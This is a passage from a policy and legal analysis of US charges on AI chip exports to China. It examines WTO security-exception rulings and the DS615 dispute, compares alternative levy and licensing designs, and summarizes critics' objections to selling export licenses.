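- relate to trade in weapons, or to trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment"; or
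- be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Governments have argued for decades about how much discretion the words "which it considers" give the member that invokes the article. No panel ruled on the question until 2019. Since then, panels have divided the decisions between the member and themselves as follows.

| Question | Who decides | What a panel checks |
|---|---|---|
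| Is the interest an essential security interest? | The government | Whether the government acts in good faith and describes the interest clearly enough |
| Is the action necessary to protect it? | The government | Whether the action is at least plausible as protection |
| Does the action relate to nuclear materials, weapons or military supplies? | The panel | Whether there is a close and genuine link |
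| Was there a war or emergency at the time? | The panel | The facts |

Article XXI(a) also lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The United States could rely on that to keep intelligence about Chinese military purchases secret. No panel has decided how much a government can withhold and still win its case.

### The 1949 vote on American export licenses

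The first dispute over Article XXI concerned American export licensing. In 1949, Czechoslovakia complained that the United States required licenses for exports to some countries but not others, and treated Eastern Europe worst. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, reconstructs the debate from the minutes.

An American official had said that the rules covered goods that would contribute to "the military potential" of the buyer. The Czechoslovak delegation objected that the GATT refers to a "military establishment", a much narrower term, because almost any industrial product can add to a country's potential for war. Delegates from Cuba and Pakistan replied that Article XXI overrides the rest of the treaty, so nobody needed to decide whether the licenses were discriminatory. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1.

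The argument matters for chips because ECRA also targets exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. But the vote is a weak precedent, because diplomats cast it early in the Cold War and gave no legal reasons. It also doesn't clearly support the claim that nobody may review a security measure, since the members answered when the chairman asked whether the United States had justified its actions.

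### Russia's transit restrictions

In 2016, Russia stopped trucks and trains from carrying goods directly from Ukraine through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The goods had to detour through Belarus under seal, and Russia banned some of them from transit altogether. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia argued that, under Article XXI, the panel had no power to review the restrictions, so it did not defend them in detail.

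The panel rejected that argument in its report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019). It reasoned that the words "which it considers" could grammatically let a government judge for itself whether an action is necessary, what its essential interests are, or even whether it meets the three clauses. It ruled out the last reading because the clauses exist to limit a government's discretion, and they would limit nothing if the government alone decided whether it met them.

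The drafting history supported the panel. In 1947, an American negotiator said the exception had to leave room for real security needs without excusing "measures which really have a commercial purpose". The negotiator's example of an emergency was the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it already rigidly controlled its trade.

The panel then set out three tests:

- **Emergency.** An emergency is a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes are not enough by themselves.
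- **Good faith.** Essential security interests concern a state's basic functions, such as protecting its territory and population from outside threats. Each government identifies its own, but it can't relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the government has to explain what it is protecting.
- **Minimum plausibility.** The action must not be so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the government took it for protection. The panel did not ask whether a milder action would have worked.

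Russia passed all three tests. The United Nations General Assembly had recognized the situation as involving armed conflict, and the restrictions concerned traffic across the border where the conflict was taking place. Russia had said very little about its security interests, but the panel found its explanation "minimally satisfactory" in those circumstances. WTO members adopted the panel's report on April 26, 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*.

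### Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster

After Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar in 2017, a pirate broadcaster copied a Qatari television network's programs on a large scale, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute it. Saudi measures also made it very difficult for the network to hire a Saudi lawyer or enforce its rights. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which contains the same security exception.

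The panel ruled in 2020 that an emergency existed and that Saudi Arabia had a real security interest in protecting itself from terrorism and extremism. It excused the measures that kept the Qatari network from getting legal help, because a government ending contact with another country's citizens could plausibly take them. But it did not excuse the failure to prosecute the pirates, because that failure did nothing to protect Saudis and also harmed companies from other countries whose programs the network had licensed.

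The same emergency therefore justified one Saudi measure but not another. A panel could likewise accept American security reasons for restricting chips and still reject a charge attached to the restrictions.

### The steel tariffs and the Hong Kong labels

In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States on two further measures. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its steel and aluminum tariffs, which rest on Section 232, as the chip duty does. Third World Network reported that the panels found that the tariffs breached Articles I and II and that the United States had not imposed them in a war or emergency. According to Jaffe, the panels did not reject the link between steel and national security, but found that general concern about metal for the military and critical infrastructure does not amount to an emergency in international relations.

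The other ruling concerned an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry a label naming China as their origin. The United States was responding to China's treatment of rights and freedoms in Hong Kong. The panel agreed that the concern was serious, but held that an emergency means "a breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states". American relations with Hong Kong and China had not deteriorated that far.

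That standard is harder to meet than the one in the Russian case, which included "heightened tension". Neither ruling binds later panels, so the United States could still argue for the older wording.

### The American claim that panels may not review

The United States has consistently argued that panels should not judge these cases. In its 2023 reply to China's complaint about chip controls, it called national security questions "political matters not susceptible to review". In the Russian case, it accepted that the panel formally had jurisdiction but said that no legal standard existed for judging a country's security needs. On this view, a panel can only record that a member has invoked Article XXI.

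The panel in the Russian case accepted that the grammar gives the American reading some support. There is also a practical argument for it. Governments are unlikely to let trade experts overrule them on defense, so rulings they ignore may damage the WTO without changing what they do.

The arguments against letting each member be the sole judge of its own security defense are legally stronger. The WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for security cases, so a panel has to treat Article XXI like any other defense. The panel in the Russian case also noted that the International Court of Justice decides legal questions even when they have a political background. If a member's own word were enough, it could escape any trade commitment. The law review article *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) examines disputes since 1949 and concludes that governments' practice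 does not support a purely self-judging reading.

The United States also has to contend with what its own delegation said in 1947. When an Australian delegate asked whether moving the security exceptions to the end of the draft charter would take them out of dispute settlement, the American delegate said it would not.

The question had little practical importance until recently. According to the Cato Institute, governments used the exception sparingly for more than seven decades and began justifying many more restrictions on security grounds only in recent years. The American prediction about compliance has so far proved correct, since the United States kept its steel tariffs after losing in 2022.

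### Applying the tests to the license rules

The license rules would probably pass the good faith test. American officials have described the chip controls as a way to slow China's military modernization, and Jaffe finds no case in which a panel rejected a government's stated security interest. The link between chips and that interest is also plausible, because the same chips can train commercial and military models.

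Licensing H200s weakens this argument but does not defeat it, because a government can reasonably think a screened commercial buyer is less dangerous than an unknown one. The rules on remote users, customer screening and physical security all address the risk that chips or computing power will reach the Chinese military.

Two other conditions are easier to challenge. BIS set the 50 percent volume cap to keep Chinese computing capabilities from exceeding American ones. In its WTO complaint, China accuses the United States of using export controls to preserve its technological "leadership", and it could cite the cap as proof. The United States could answer that computing power is now a military resource, which a panel would probably find plausible. The condition that exports must not delay American customers' orders is harder to defend, because it protects American buyers and does not affect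 what the Chinese military obtains. A panel following the Saudi case could reject that condition and excuse the rest of the rule.

A panel might also look at how much discretion officials have. In the dispute over Chinese raw materials, the panel said a member may use licenses to carry out a restriction that an exception already covers, as long as officials do not have undefined power to refuse them. BIS has wide discretion over H200 applications, but it has published its criteria.

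The larger difficulty is fitting the rules into one of the three clauses. The nuclear clause clearly doesn't apply. For the emergency clause, the United States could argue that tension over Taiwan is a "latent armed conflict," the term used in the Russian case. China would reply that the two governments extended their trade truce in November 2026 and that the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. Those facts are hard to reconcile with a near-breakdown in relations.

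### Whether AI chips count as military supplies

The clause on military supplies is the better choice for the United States because it doesn't require an emergency, though no panel has applied it. Jaffe relies on a test that the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda proposed in 2021, based on how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive and widely usable they are, and whether the country imposing the control faces military tension. Ikeda would treat chips built to military specifications as "implements of war". Ordinary commercial chips would fall under the clause only if someone was obtaining them to supply a military.

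Reuters reported in January 2024 that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. Jaffe concludes from this that a ban on commercial chips would probably satisfy the clause, although the outcome is uncertain.

Jaffe expects the words "relating to" to be an easy standard for the United States to meet, which may be slightly too optimistic. The panel in the Russian case said they require a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means", which a panel decides for itself. That is stricter than asking whether a measure is implausible.

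It is also unclear whose purpose counts. If Alibaba buys H200s to run a shopping service, nobody is making that trade to supply an army. The United States can answer that the clause covers indirect supply, that Chinese policy encourages the military use of commercial technology, and that officials can't tell in advance which civilian buyers will pass chips on to the military. A control that applied only to openly military buyers would be easy to evade. This is a good argument for requiring licenses for sales to all buyers and for denying some of those licenses.

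The national security defense is a poor justification for a charge on licensed exports. Under the January 2026 rule, an applicant must show that the buyer has no military use for the chips, so the duty on H200 sales to China applies to trade that BIS has already judged to be civilian. If the United States told a panel that those sales supply the Chinese military, it would have to explain why it had licensed them.

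The clause does not require the military establishment to be foreign, so the United States could instead argue that the duty protects supplies for its own armed forces. Trump's proclamation is about dependence on foreign factories, which fits that argument. But it exempts chips for the public sector, so the duty does not apply to the imports that supply the American military.

### Whether a price weakens the claim of security

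Even if a panel accepted that a charge fell within one of the clauses, the United States would still need to show that the charge was plausible as protection for its security interests. The 15 percent Nvidia pays on an H20 does not change how powerful the chip is or who buys it.

Official descriptions of the H20 make the defense harder to argue. The Trump administration said renewed sales carried minimal risk because the chip was already widely sold in China, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best chip", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump's unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks* (2025). The payment has little to protect against if the risk is minimal, and it doesn't reduce the risk if it is serious.

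The government could take a middle position and argue that the chip poses a moderate risk, but that the benefit of keeping Chinese firms on American technology outweighs it. Lutnick made a similar argument. This would justify granting the licenses but not charging for them.

Revenue is not a security interest as panels have used the term. If raising revenue counted because it helps fund the armed forces, Article XXI would excuse every tariff. China could quote Trump's remarks about wanting Nvidia to pay the United States as evidence that the charge is meant to raise revenue.

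The payment could also weaken the defense of the underlying control. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, warned that it signals to China and American allies that security principles are "negotiable for the right fee". American Action Forum's *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* argues that the payment casts doubt on the security reasons for the policy. China could argue to a panel that a government that lifts a restriction for money never needed it.

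Charging for licenses does little to show that the United States adopted its chip controls for reasons other than security. It began its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, almost three years before anyone proposed a payment, and a later president's reasons for relaxing a rule are poor evidence of why an earlier one adopted it. A panel would also be reluctant to find that a government had acted in bad faith on defense. The charge would weaken the security defense of the licenses it applied to more than that of the refusals still in force.

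The 25 percent duty is also a problem because its official justification, dependence on imports, closely resembles the one that failed for steel. If the United States instead told a panel that the duty was part of its policy toward China, importers could quote that statement in US courts.

### The best defense of a charge

The United States would first invoke the freedom Article XXI gives governments to choose their tools. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* argues that the article limits when a member may act but not how, so a member can use tariffs, trade bans or other instruments. Nothing in the article specifically excludes charges. The United States could add that a charge restricts trade less than the ban it replaced. But the exception covers actions that protect security, and a charge does not qualify just because it is milder than a ban that would.

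A stronger argument is that a higher price reduces the number of chips that reach China. Suppose Chinese firms would order 100,000 H200s at $30,000 each, and the seller adds $5,000 to cover the duty. If each 1 percent rise in price cuts orders by 1 percent, the firms would order about 17,000 fewer chips. That is a real reduction in the computing power they would gain, and a panel applying the plausibility test would not ask whether a quota would have worked better.

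But the argument depends on the volume cap. If the cap allows only 50,000 chips, the seller ships 50,000 with or without the duty, and the charge just moves money to the Treasury. The duty reduces the total only when Chinese demand is already below the cap. The documents behind the duty also don't mention limiting sales to China. A charge meant to limit risk would probably be higher for more dangerous chips, but Huang was ready to pay the same 25 percent on the more advanced Blackwell chips.

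The United States could also present the duty as one part of a system in which chips enter the country, pass a test and leave under license. Panels do consider how measures work together. But the testing, screening and volume cap would all work as before without the duty, which suggests that the duty contributes nothing to the system's security purpose.

The government's best argument is that the test is lenient. Russia passed it while saying almost nothing about its reasons. But Russia was close to an armed conflict, and the panel said that governments further from war must explain themselves more fully. A panel may also reject the defense before considering whether the charges are plausible as a security measure. The United States lost the steel and Hong Kong cases because it could not show an emergency.

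### China's complaint about American chip controls

China filed a WTO complaint, DS615, on December 12, 2022, two months after BIS imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The case remains open. Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade* that China accuses the United States of "over-generalizing" national security. In its filings, China says that the American control list covers about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements. It alleges breaches of GATT Articles I, X and XI and of the WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property.

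China has expanded the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. The United States let Taiwan join the talks but refused Russia. China had not asked for a panel when Jaffe's article appeared in April 2026, and it does not appear to have done so since.

DS615 does not cover either charge, because the complaint was last amended seven months before the 15 percent payment. China would have to amend it again or file a new case to challenge them.

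China has reasons not to pursue the case further. A ruling that reads Article XXI narrowly would restrict China's own security defense of its rare earth licensing. As a third party in the Russian case, China agreed that panels could review security claims but urged "extreme caution". A win would also be hard to enforce.

### What a ruling would change

If China won before a WTO panel, the United States would almost certainly appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. It did this in January 2023 with the steel and Hong Kong rulings. China then couldn't get WTO permission to retaliate.

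The United States has stayed out of the interim arbitration arrangement, but some of its allies have joined. If Japan or the Netherlands, an EU member, charged for exports of chipmaking equipment to China, arbitrators could hear an appeal in any resulting dispute, and their ruling would be binding. An ally that copied the American charges could therefore face a legal risk that the United States does not.

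Even a binding ruling would give China only the right to retaliate, up to the harm it suffered. If Chinese buyers paid $5,000 extra on each of 50,000 chips a year, arbitrators might let China raise barriers against about $250 million of American trade annually. The ruling would not help a chip company either, because American law bars private parties from challenging federal measures for breaching WTO agreements.

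Governments sometimes retaliate without waiting for WTO permission. After the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2018, China and several others treated them as "safeguards", temporary tariffs that protect an industry from a surge in imports. WTO rules allow quicker retaliation against safeguards. In August 2023, a panel ruled against China's retaliation because the United States had acted under the security exception, not the safeguard rules. China also appealed this ruling to the empty Appellate Body. Invoking Article XXI can therefore make quick retaliation against a charge unlawful, even if the security defense would eventually fail.

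One route, called a non-violation complaint, avoids judging American security. The American delegate said in 1947 that a country hurt by a security measure could seek redress even if the measure broke no rule. The complaining government must show that the measure took away a benefit it could reasonably expect from the treaty. If it wins, the other side does not have to withdraw the measure but should offer some adjustment, such as compensation. China would struggle to prove the lost benefit, since the United States never promised to sell it advanced chips, and the United States could appeal that ruling as well.

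### What members said in 2025 and 2026

When India and other members treated the 2025 US steel and aluminum tariffs as safeguards, the United States replied that it had imposed them for security reasons under Article XXI. That December, it listed essential security among its topics for WTO reform and argued again that each member judges its own security needs.

Members could settle the meaning of Article XXI by adopting an official interpretation, which takes a three-quarters majority, but they have not done so. The reform talks in October 2026 had tracks on decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field (WTO, 2026), but no separate track for security. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described the talks as producing many ideas but offering little prospect of agreement. The WTO's General Council ended a two-day meeting that month without concrete decisions (Law360,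 *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

Dispute settlement reform has made little more progress. World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India* (2026) reported that earlier talks had produced several options, which members might need to reconfirm and narrow down. The United States is unlikely to accept a working appeal body that could rule on its security claims, so members will probably have to resolve the two disagreements together.

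## Designing a charge that would be lawful and would last

Trump created the 25 percent duty by proclamation, so a later president could end it the same way, and the 15 percent payment never had a legal document behind it. Governments have charged for strategic exports in other ways, some of which lasted for decades. A charge on chips would need to pass four tests to last as long:

- It survives a challenge in court. In the United States, that takes a clear statute and a design that doesn't tax exports.
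- It survives a change of government, which is more likely if Congress has written it into law.
- Allies can copy it.
- Other states accept it, or at least tolerate it.

The test about allies matters because the United States can't control chips alone. Janet Egan, who used to work on technology policy for the Australian government, pointed out in a podcast episode about the 15 percent payment that American limits on chips achieve little if the Netherlands sells China the machines to make its own (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws*).

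### Fees that match the cost of licensing

Arms exporters already pay for most of the office that regulates them. Every company that makes, exports or brokers defense goods must register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee. The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), a rule that took effect in January 2025, raised the fees for the first time in fifteen years.

A company now pays $3,000 if it received no approvals in the previous year and $4,000 if it received one to five, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Import Export Registration Fees to See Significant Increase*. Each approval beyond five adds $1,100, so a company with 25 approvals pays $26,000. The department expected to collect about $67.2 million a year from roughly 14,500 companies, compared with a budget of nearly $60 million.

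The fee hardly depends on the value of the goods. A license for $1 billion of missiles adds the same $1,100 to it as a license for $1 million of spare parts. That makes the fee similar to the tobacco stamp that the Supreme Court upheld in *Pace*. But it has two weaknesses. It should bring in about 12 percent more than the office spends, and the department says the money also pays for services to the general public. That kind of spending led Judge Ho to call the oil charge a tax. Most companies pay only a few thousand dollars a year, so they have little reason to sue.

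Nuclear exports are a less encouraging precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges reactor applicants for the staff hours and contractors used on their applications. It used to charge for export licenses too, but eCFR's *Schedule of Fees*, current to August 2026, lists no fee for them. The commission now leaves the cost of export licensing out of the budget that its fees have to cover. A cost-based fee can disappear without a court ruling or a new president because it raises so little that an agency may prefer to do without it.

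For chips, Congress would first have to amend ECRA's ban on license fees. The State Department's figures give a rough idea of what a fee might raise. Its office expected to handle about 26,000 applications on a budget of $60 million, or about $2,300 each. At that rate, the 38,000 applications BIS handled in fiscal 2023 would bring in about $87 million. The 25 percent duty would raise about as much from 17,500 H200s with a customs value of $20,000 each.

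Other governments would have little to object to, since the GATT allows such fees. Allies could adopt the same fee without legal risk.

### Recovering public research money

The US government has also charged foreign buyers for research that American taxpayers financed. The Defense Department began adding such a charge to sales of major weapons in 1967. According to GAO's *Military Exports* (1995), officials calculated it by dividing the cost of research and other one-time work by the number of units they expected to be made for all customers.

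As a result, the charges on 68 weapons ranged from 0.07 to 15.95 percent of the acquisition cost and averaged 5.18 percent. The charge was $4,152 on the Copperhead, a guided artillery shell that cost $34,057, and $2 on a simpler shell that cost $456.

Congress wrote the charge into law in 1976, but only for sales between governments. For commercial sales, in which an American contractor deals directly with the foreign buyer, the charge remained a department policy. The department dropped the commercial charge, which had brought in $222.1 million over fiscal years 1990 to 1992, in 1992 to make American firms more competitive. The statutory charge on sales between governments continued.

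Much of the charge has gone uncollected, however, because the law allows waivers for close allies and for sales that might otherwise be lost. In fiscal 1994, the department collected $181 million and waived $273 million, mainly for Norway and Turkey. GAO's *Foreign Military Sales* (2018) found that officials reviewed 813 waiver requests in fiscal years 2012 to 2017, denied three, and approved waivers worth almost $16 billion. A charge with exceptions for important customers can stay in the law for half a century but bring in only part of the possible revenue.

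A charge on sales between governments raises no obvious constitutional problem, since the government is setting a price as the seller. The abandoned charge on commercial sales was closer to a chip levy. Its best legal defense would have been that buyers were paying for designs the public had financed.

That defense would justify only a small charge on accelerators, because Nvidia paid for most of their development. If the government had contributed $200 million to a chip that would sell two million units, the formula would produce a charge of $100 a chip, or 0.5 percent of a $20,000 customs value. The government could raise more by charging a flat percentage, which GAO suggested in 1986 as a simpler method for weapons, but a flat rate isn't tied to the government's costs. For one each of 27 aircraft, the formula produced $29.9 million, while a flat 10 percent would have produced $67.9 million.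 A court would probably call the extra $38 million a tax.

Contracts offer a safer way to recover the money. When the Commerce Department offered subsidies for American chip factories in 2023, it required companies that received more than $150 million to share some of any profits well above their forecasts. A company accepts such a term in exchange for public money, and the term covers its sales everywhere, so it doesn't tax exports. The term can't apply to companies that took no subsidy, or to chips already on the market.

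### Taxes on all profits or production

Congress can tax an exporter as long as it taxes everyone else in the same way and does so before the goods begin their journey abroad. The American tax on coal shows how easily a general tax can break that rule. Since 1978, mining companies have paid a per-ton tax on coal to support miners with black lung disease. The tax applied to coal sold at home and abroad, but in *Ranger Fuel v. United States* (1998) a federal court in Virginia held that the government could not collect it on coal sold for export. The Internal Revenue Service then stopped collecting it on exports.

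A tax on net profit is legally safer. In the earlier example of 1,000 chips, the seller makes $9.8 million before any charge. The 21 percent federal corporate tax takes about $2.1 million of that, before deductions that can lower the rate on export income. That is about 40 percent of the $5 million that the 25 percent duty collects, and the corporate tax raises no export tax question. Matching the duty would take a profits tax of 51 percent, which Congress would have to apply to domestic profits as well.

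A production tax would miss chips made in Taiwan, because Congress can't tax manufacturing there. Congress could instead tax every accelerator that companies sell or use in the United States, at the same rate for domestic and imported chips, which the GATT allows. American buyers would pay most of this tax. BIS's volume cap requires two American sales for each Chinese one, so a tax of $5,000 per chip would collect at least $10,000 from American customers for every $5,000 it collected on a chip bound for China.

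Lawmakers have begun to propose general taxes on AI, though not as a charge for exports. Representative Greg Casar is a sponsor of a House bill that would tax AI companies on revenue or on tokens, the fragments of text that models process (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The tax rate would depend on the unemployment rate, and a trust fund would spend the money on job programs (Thomson Reuters, *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*).

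Senator Ron Wyden asked for public comments by August 31 on an excise tax on new data centers (Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner announced a package in July that also includes a new tax and would require AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models before release (King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*).

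Critics think such taxes would slow a useful technology. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that automation lowers prices and eventually creates jobs, so the government should focus on retraining workers. Another objection is that a domestic computing tax would raise costs for the American developers whose lead the export controls protect.

Rented computing may fall outside the constitutional ban, because the Export Clause covers "Articles" and a Chinese company that rents time on a server in Texas imports no article. Congress might be able to tax that rental, although the Supreme Court has extended the clause to services closely tied to shipping goods. ECRA's fee ban would still apply if officials collected the money as a license fee.

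### Letting another country collect the charge

The United States has had another government tax exports on its behalf. American sawmills had long complained that Canadian provinces sold timber too cheaply, and the United States had collected about $5 billion in extra duties on Canadian lumber. Under the Softwood Lumber Agreement of 2006, the United States returned about $4 billion of that, and Canada agreed to tax its lumber exports to the United States.

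The rate depended on the price of lumber, so Canada charged most when low prices hurt American mills most.

| Price per thousand board feet | Canadian export charge |
|---|---|
| Above $355 | None |
| $336 to $355 | 5 percent |
| $316 to $335 | 10 percent |
| $315 or less | 15 percent |

Provinces could choose lower rates of 2.5 to 5 percent if they also accepted limits on volume. Canada kept the revenue. An arbitration tribunal in London handled disputes and ruled against Canada in one. The agreement continued under a new American president and ended in October 2015, after a two-year extension. The United States imposed duties on Canadian lumber again in 2017.

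Taiwan would be the natural collector of a charge on chips. The Export Clause limits Congress, so it would not stop Taiwan from charging for accelerators that leave its factories for China. Taiwan also seems to have made no WTO commitment against export taxes. If Taiwan set the charge and kept the money, no American statute would have to change. If it passed a share to the US government, a challenger could argue that Congress had laid the tax through an agent, and the agreement would need firmer legal backing.

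The comparison fails because China would be paying more for chips and would not agree to it. Canada's charge raised prices for American buyers, but the American government had asked for it. China could complain at the WTO that Taiwan was taxing sales to China and not to others. Taiwan would also be taxing its most important industry at the request of the United States, which would have to offer something valuable in return.

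### A levy agreed among producing countries

Several producers can also agree to charge together, so that buyers can't avoid the charge by switching suppliers. Bauxite, the ore of aluminum, is a useful precedent. In 1974, Jamaica and other producing countries formed the International Bauxite Association, and Jamaica imposed a levy worth 7.5 percent of the price of aluminum, which raised its bauxite revenue several times over. Some Caribbean producers imposed similar levies, but Australia, a major producer and fellow member, did not. Within two years Jamaica's output had fallen by about a third, partly because of a recession and partly because aluminum companies bought more ore elsewhere.

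Chipmaking is more concentrated than bauxite mining ever was. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States control nearly all of the factories, memory and equipment that advanced accelerators need. China would be the producer outside the group, and a levy on foreign chips would make Huawei's accelerators more attractive to Chinese buyers, much as Jamaica's bauxite levy helped Australia.

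The United States also couldn't collect its part, because the Constitution bars a levy on chips leaving the country and a treaty can't override it. The Netherlands can't set its own customs duties, because the European Union sets them for all its members. A levy on China alone would breach the GATT's most-favored-nation rule, and a levy on every destination would conflict with the trade agreements these countries have with one another. Japan and the European Union would also face binding arbitration if China sued.

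### Controls with no payment

A government can also restrict chips without charging anything. BIS did this in November 2026 when it restricted remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data center in another country without handling the chips. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments.

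The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A seller needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is the capacity of roughly 690 to 860 chips in the H200's performance band. BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting its servers between buildings.

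The license requirement also applies if a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. Because of the risk of smuggling, BIS added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

The rule sets only a numerical limit, while the H200 policy also sets a charge. Nobody can pay to go above 12 million TPP, and the Treasury loses no revenue when a reviewer refuses a license. The rule also leaves room for Egan's 2025 idea of renting chips to Chinese firms instead of selling them. Trusted American cloud companies would own the hardware, Chinese customers could use it up to a limit, and the United States could cut off access if relations worsened.

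BIS can adopt such rules under ECRA as it stands, and ECRA shields them from most lawsuits, though Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data center deals contestable. These rules are most vulnerable to a change of government. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration stopped enforcing four months later. That system did not last even though it imposed no charge.

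The November rule could be short-lived too. BIS issued it as an interim rule and will take comments until January 19, 2027. The Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the administration was divided over how to regulate chip sales and that officials were preparing for a Chinese response.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Legal change the US would need | Survives court | Survives a change of government | Allies can copy it | Other states tolerate it |
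|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based license fee | Amend ECRA's fee ban | Probably | Probably, though agencies may stop collecting | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery of research costs | New statute, or terms in future subsidy contracts | Uncertain as an export charge, likely as a contract term | Only if in a statute or contract, and waivers may empty it | Yes, where they funded the research | Probably, if all buyers pay alike |
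| General tax on profits or production | Ordinary tax law | Yes, if it applies before export and to everyone | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Charge that Taiwan collects and keeps | None | Yes | For the term of the agreement | Depends on Taiwan | China would object |
| Levy agreed among producers | Constitutional amendment | No | Unlikely without US participation | Only with legal risk | China would object |
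| Controls with no payment | None | Probably | Not reliably | Yes | China objects, but a security defense is plausible |

No ordinary statute could legalize an American levy on chips exported from an American state, whether Congress called it a duty, a revenue share or a license fee above cost. The only possible exception is for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, and a tax on those sales alone would still breach the GATT.

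An auction of licenses would fail for the same reason. If the government capped exports at 50,000 chips, for example, sellers could bid for the right to ship them, but the winners would still be paying for permission to export. A 1979 trade law lets the president auction import licenses, but Congress has passed no similar law for exports, and no bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to propose one for chips. An open auction would still treat sellers more fairly than a private negotiation.

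### The dispute over selling licenses

The case for a price on licenses rests on revenue, market share and a lower volume of sales. The revenue is small for a government. In the podcast discussion with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that the 15 percent payment would raise hundreds of millions of dollars. That looks too low, since Winter-Levy started from about $15 billion in lost sales, and 15 percent of that is $2.25 billion. Even the higher figure is about 0.04 percent of annual federal revenue. Peter Harrell, the former security official, mentioned a better version of the revenue argument from the investor Mark Cuban, that Trump may have gotten some tax out of large technology companies after Democrats had failed to for 20 years. A general profits tax would do that more reliably.

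Supporters also want Chinese developers to keep using American technology. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the aim was to get them "addicted to the American technology stack", according to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States did not want Huawei's products to become the world standard. David Sacks proposed judging every export control by asking, "What maximizes our global market share?", according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. These arguments support selling chips but count against charging for their export, because a charge makes American chips more expensive or less profitable relative to Huawei's. The Defense Department dropped its charge on commercial arms sales for the same reason.

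The claim that a price reduces sales was also made in 1995, when arms control advocates told GAO that research charges would keep some weapons out of unstable regions. Defense officials disagreed and thought that ending the charges would not harm security. For chips, a charge reduces sales only if it raises the price. Harrell pointed out that the H20 was an old design with low production costs, so Nvidia could absorb 15 percent and still earn a high margin. Egan had read reports that Nvidia was already giving Chinese buyers discounts to win market share. Nvidia might therefore not raise its price at all, and the number of chips sold would stay the same.

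Most critics object more to trading licenses for payment than to the amount. Thea Kendler, a former licensing official, told Export Compliance Daily that a quid pro quo "doesn't belong in national security" and might not treat all companies fairly. Wendy Cutler, a former trade negotiator, wrote that licenses appeared to be "up for sale". Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, warned against a precedent that gives the government a reason to approve sales. Some BIS employees, including lawyers, learned about the arrangement from the news.

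Harrell made the same point about budgets, saying that agencies would issue harmful licenses "because they want the cash". BIS, the licensing office, has less incentive to do this than the quote suggests because it keeps none of the money. The incentive is stronger for the president and the commerce secretary, who decide chip policy and can claim credit for the revenue. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warns of this conflict in *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga* (Lincicome, 2026), arguing that trouble is inevitable when the government goes from referee to player.

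The administration tightened its chip controls in November 2026 even though it had a share in sales. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because so few H200s had reached China that the government had little revenue to lose.

The most serious harm may be to relations with allies. The Netherlands and Japan have given up sales of chipmaking machines at Washington's request. Rostoum and Eitel, in *Chip Challenge Goodbye Export Controls*, ask why Europeans should keep doing so if the United States sells exceptions to its own rules. Dropping the payment would not fully answer them, because a government can also weaken its controls by trading them for rare earths. The administration allowed H20 sales as part of a trade truce with Beijing before it demanded the 15 percent. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that the deal suggested politics, not an assessment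 of Chinese military power, was deciding what the government would ban.

The critics' objections are strong against a percentage that a president negotiates with one company, but weak against a fixed fee that every applicant pays. The State Department charges $1,100 per export approval under its arms registration system, and no one seriously accuses it of selling approvals, even for missiles.

### What chip controls could use a levy for

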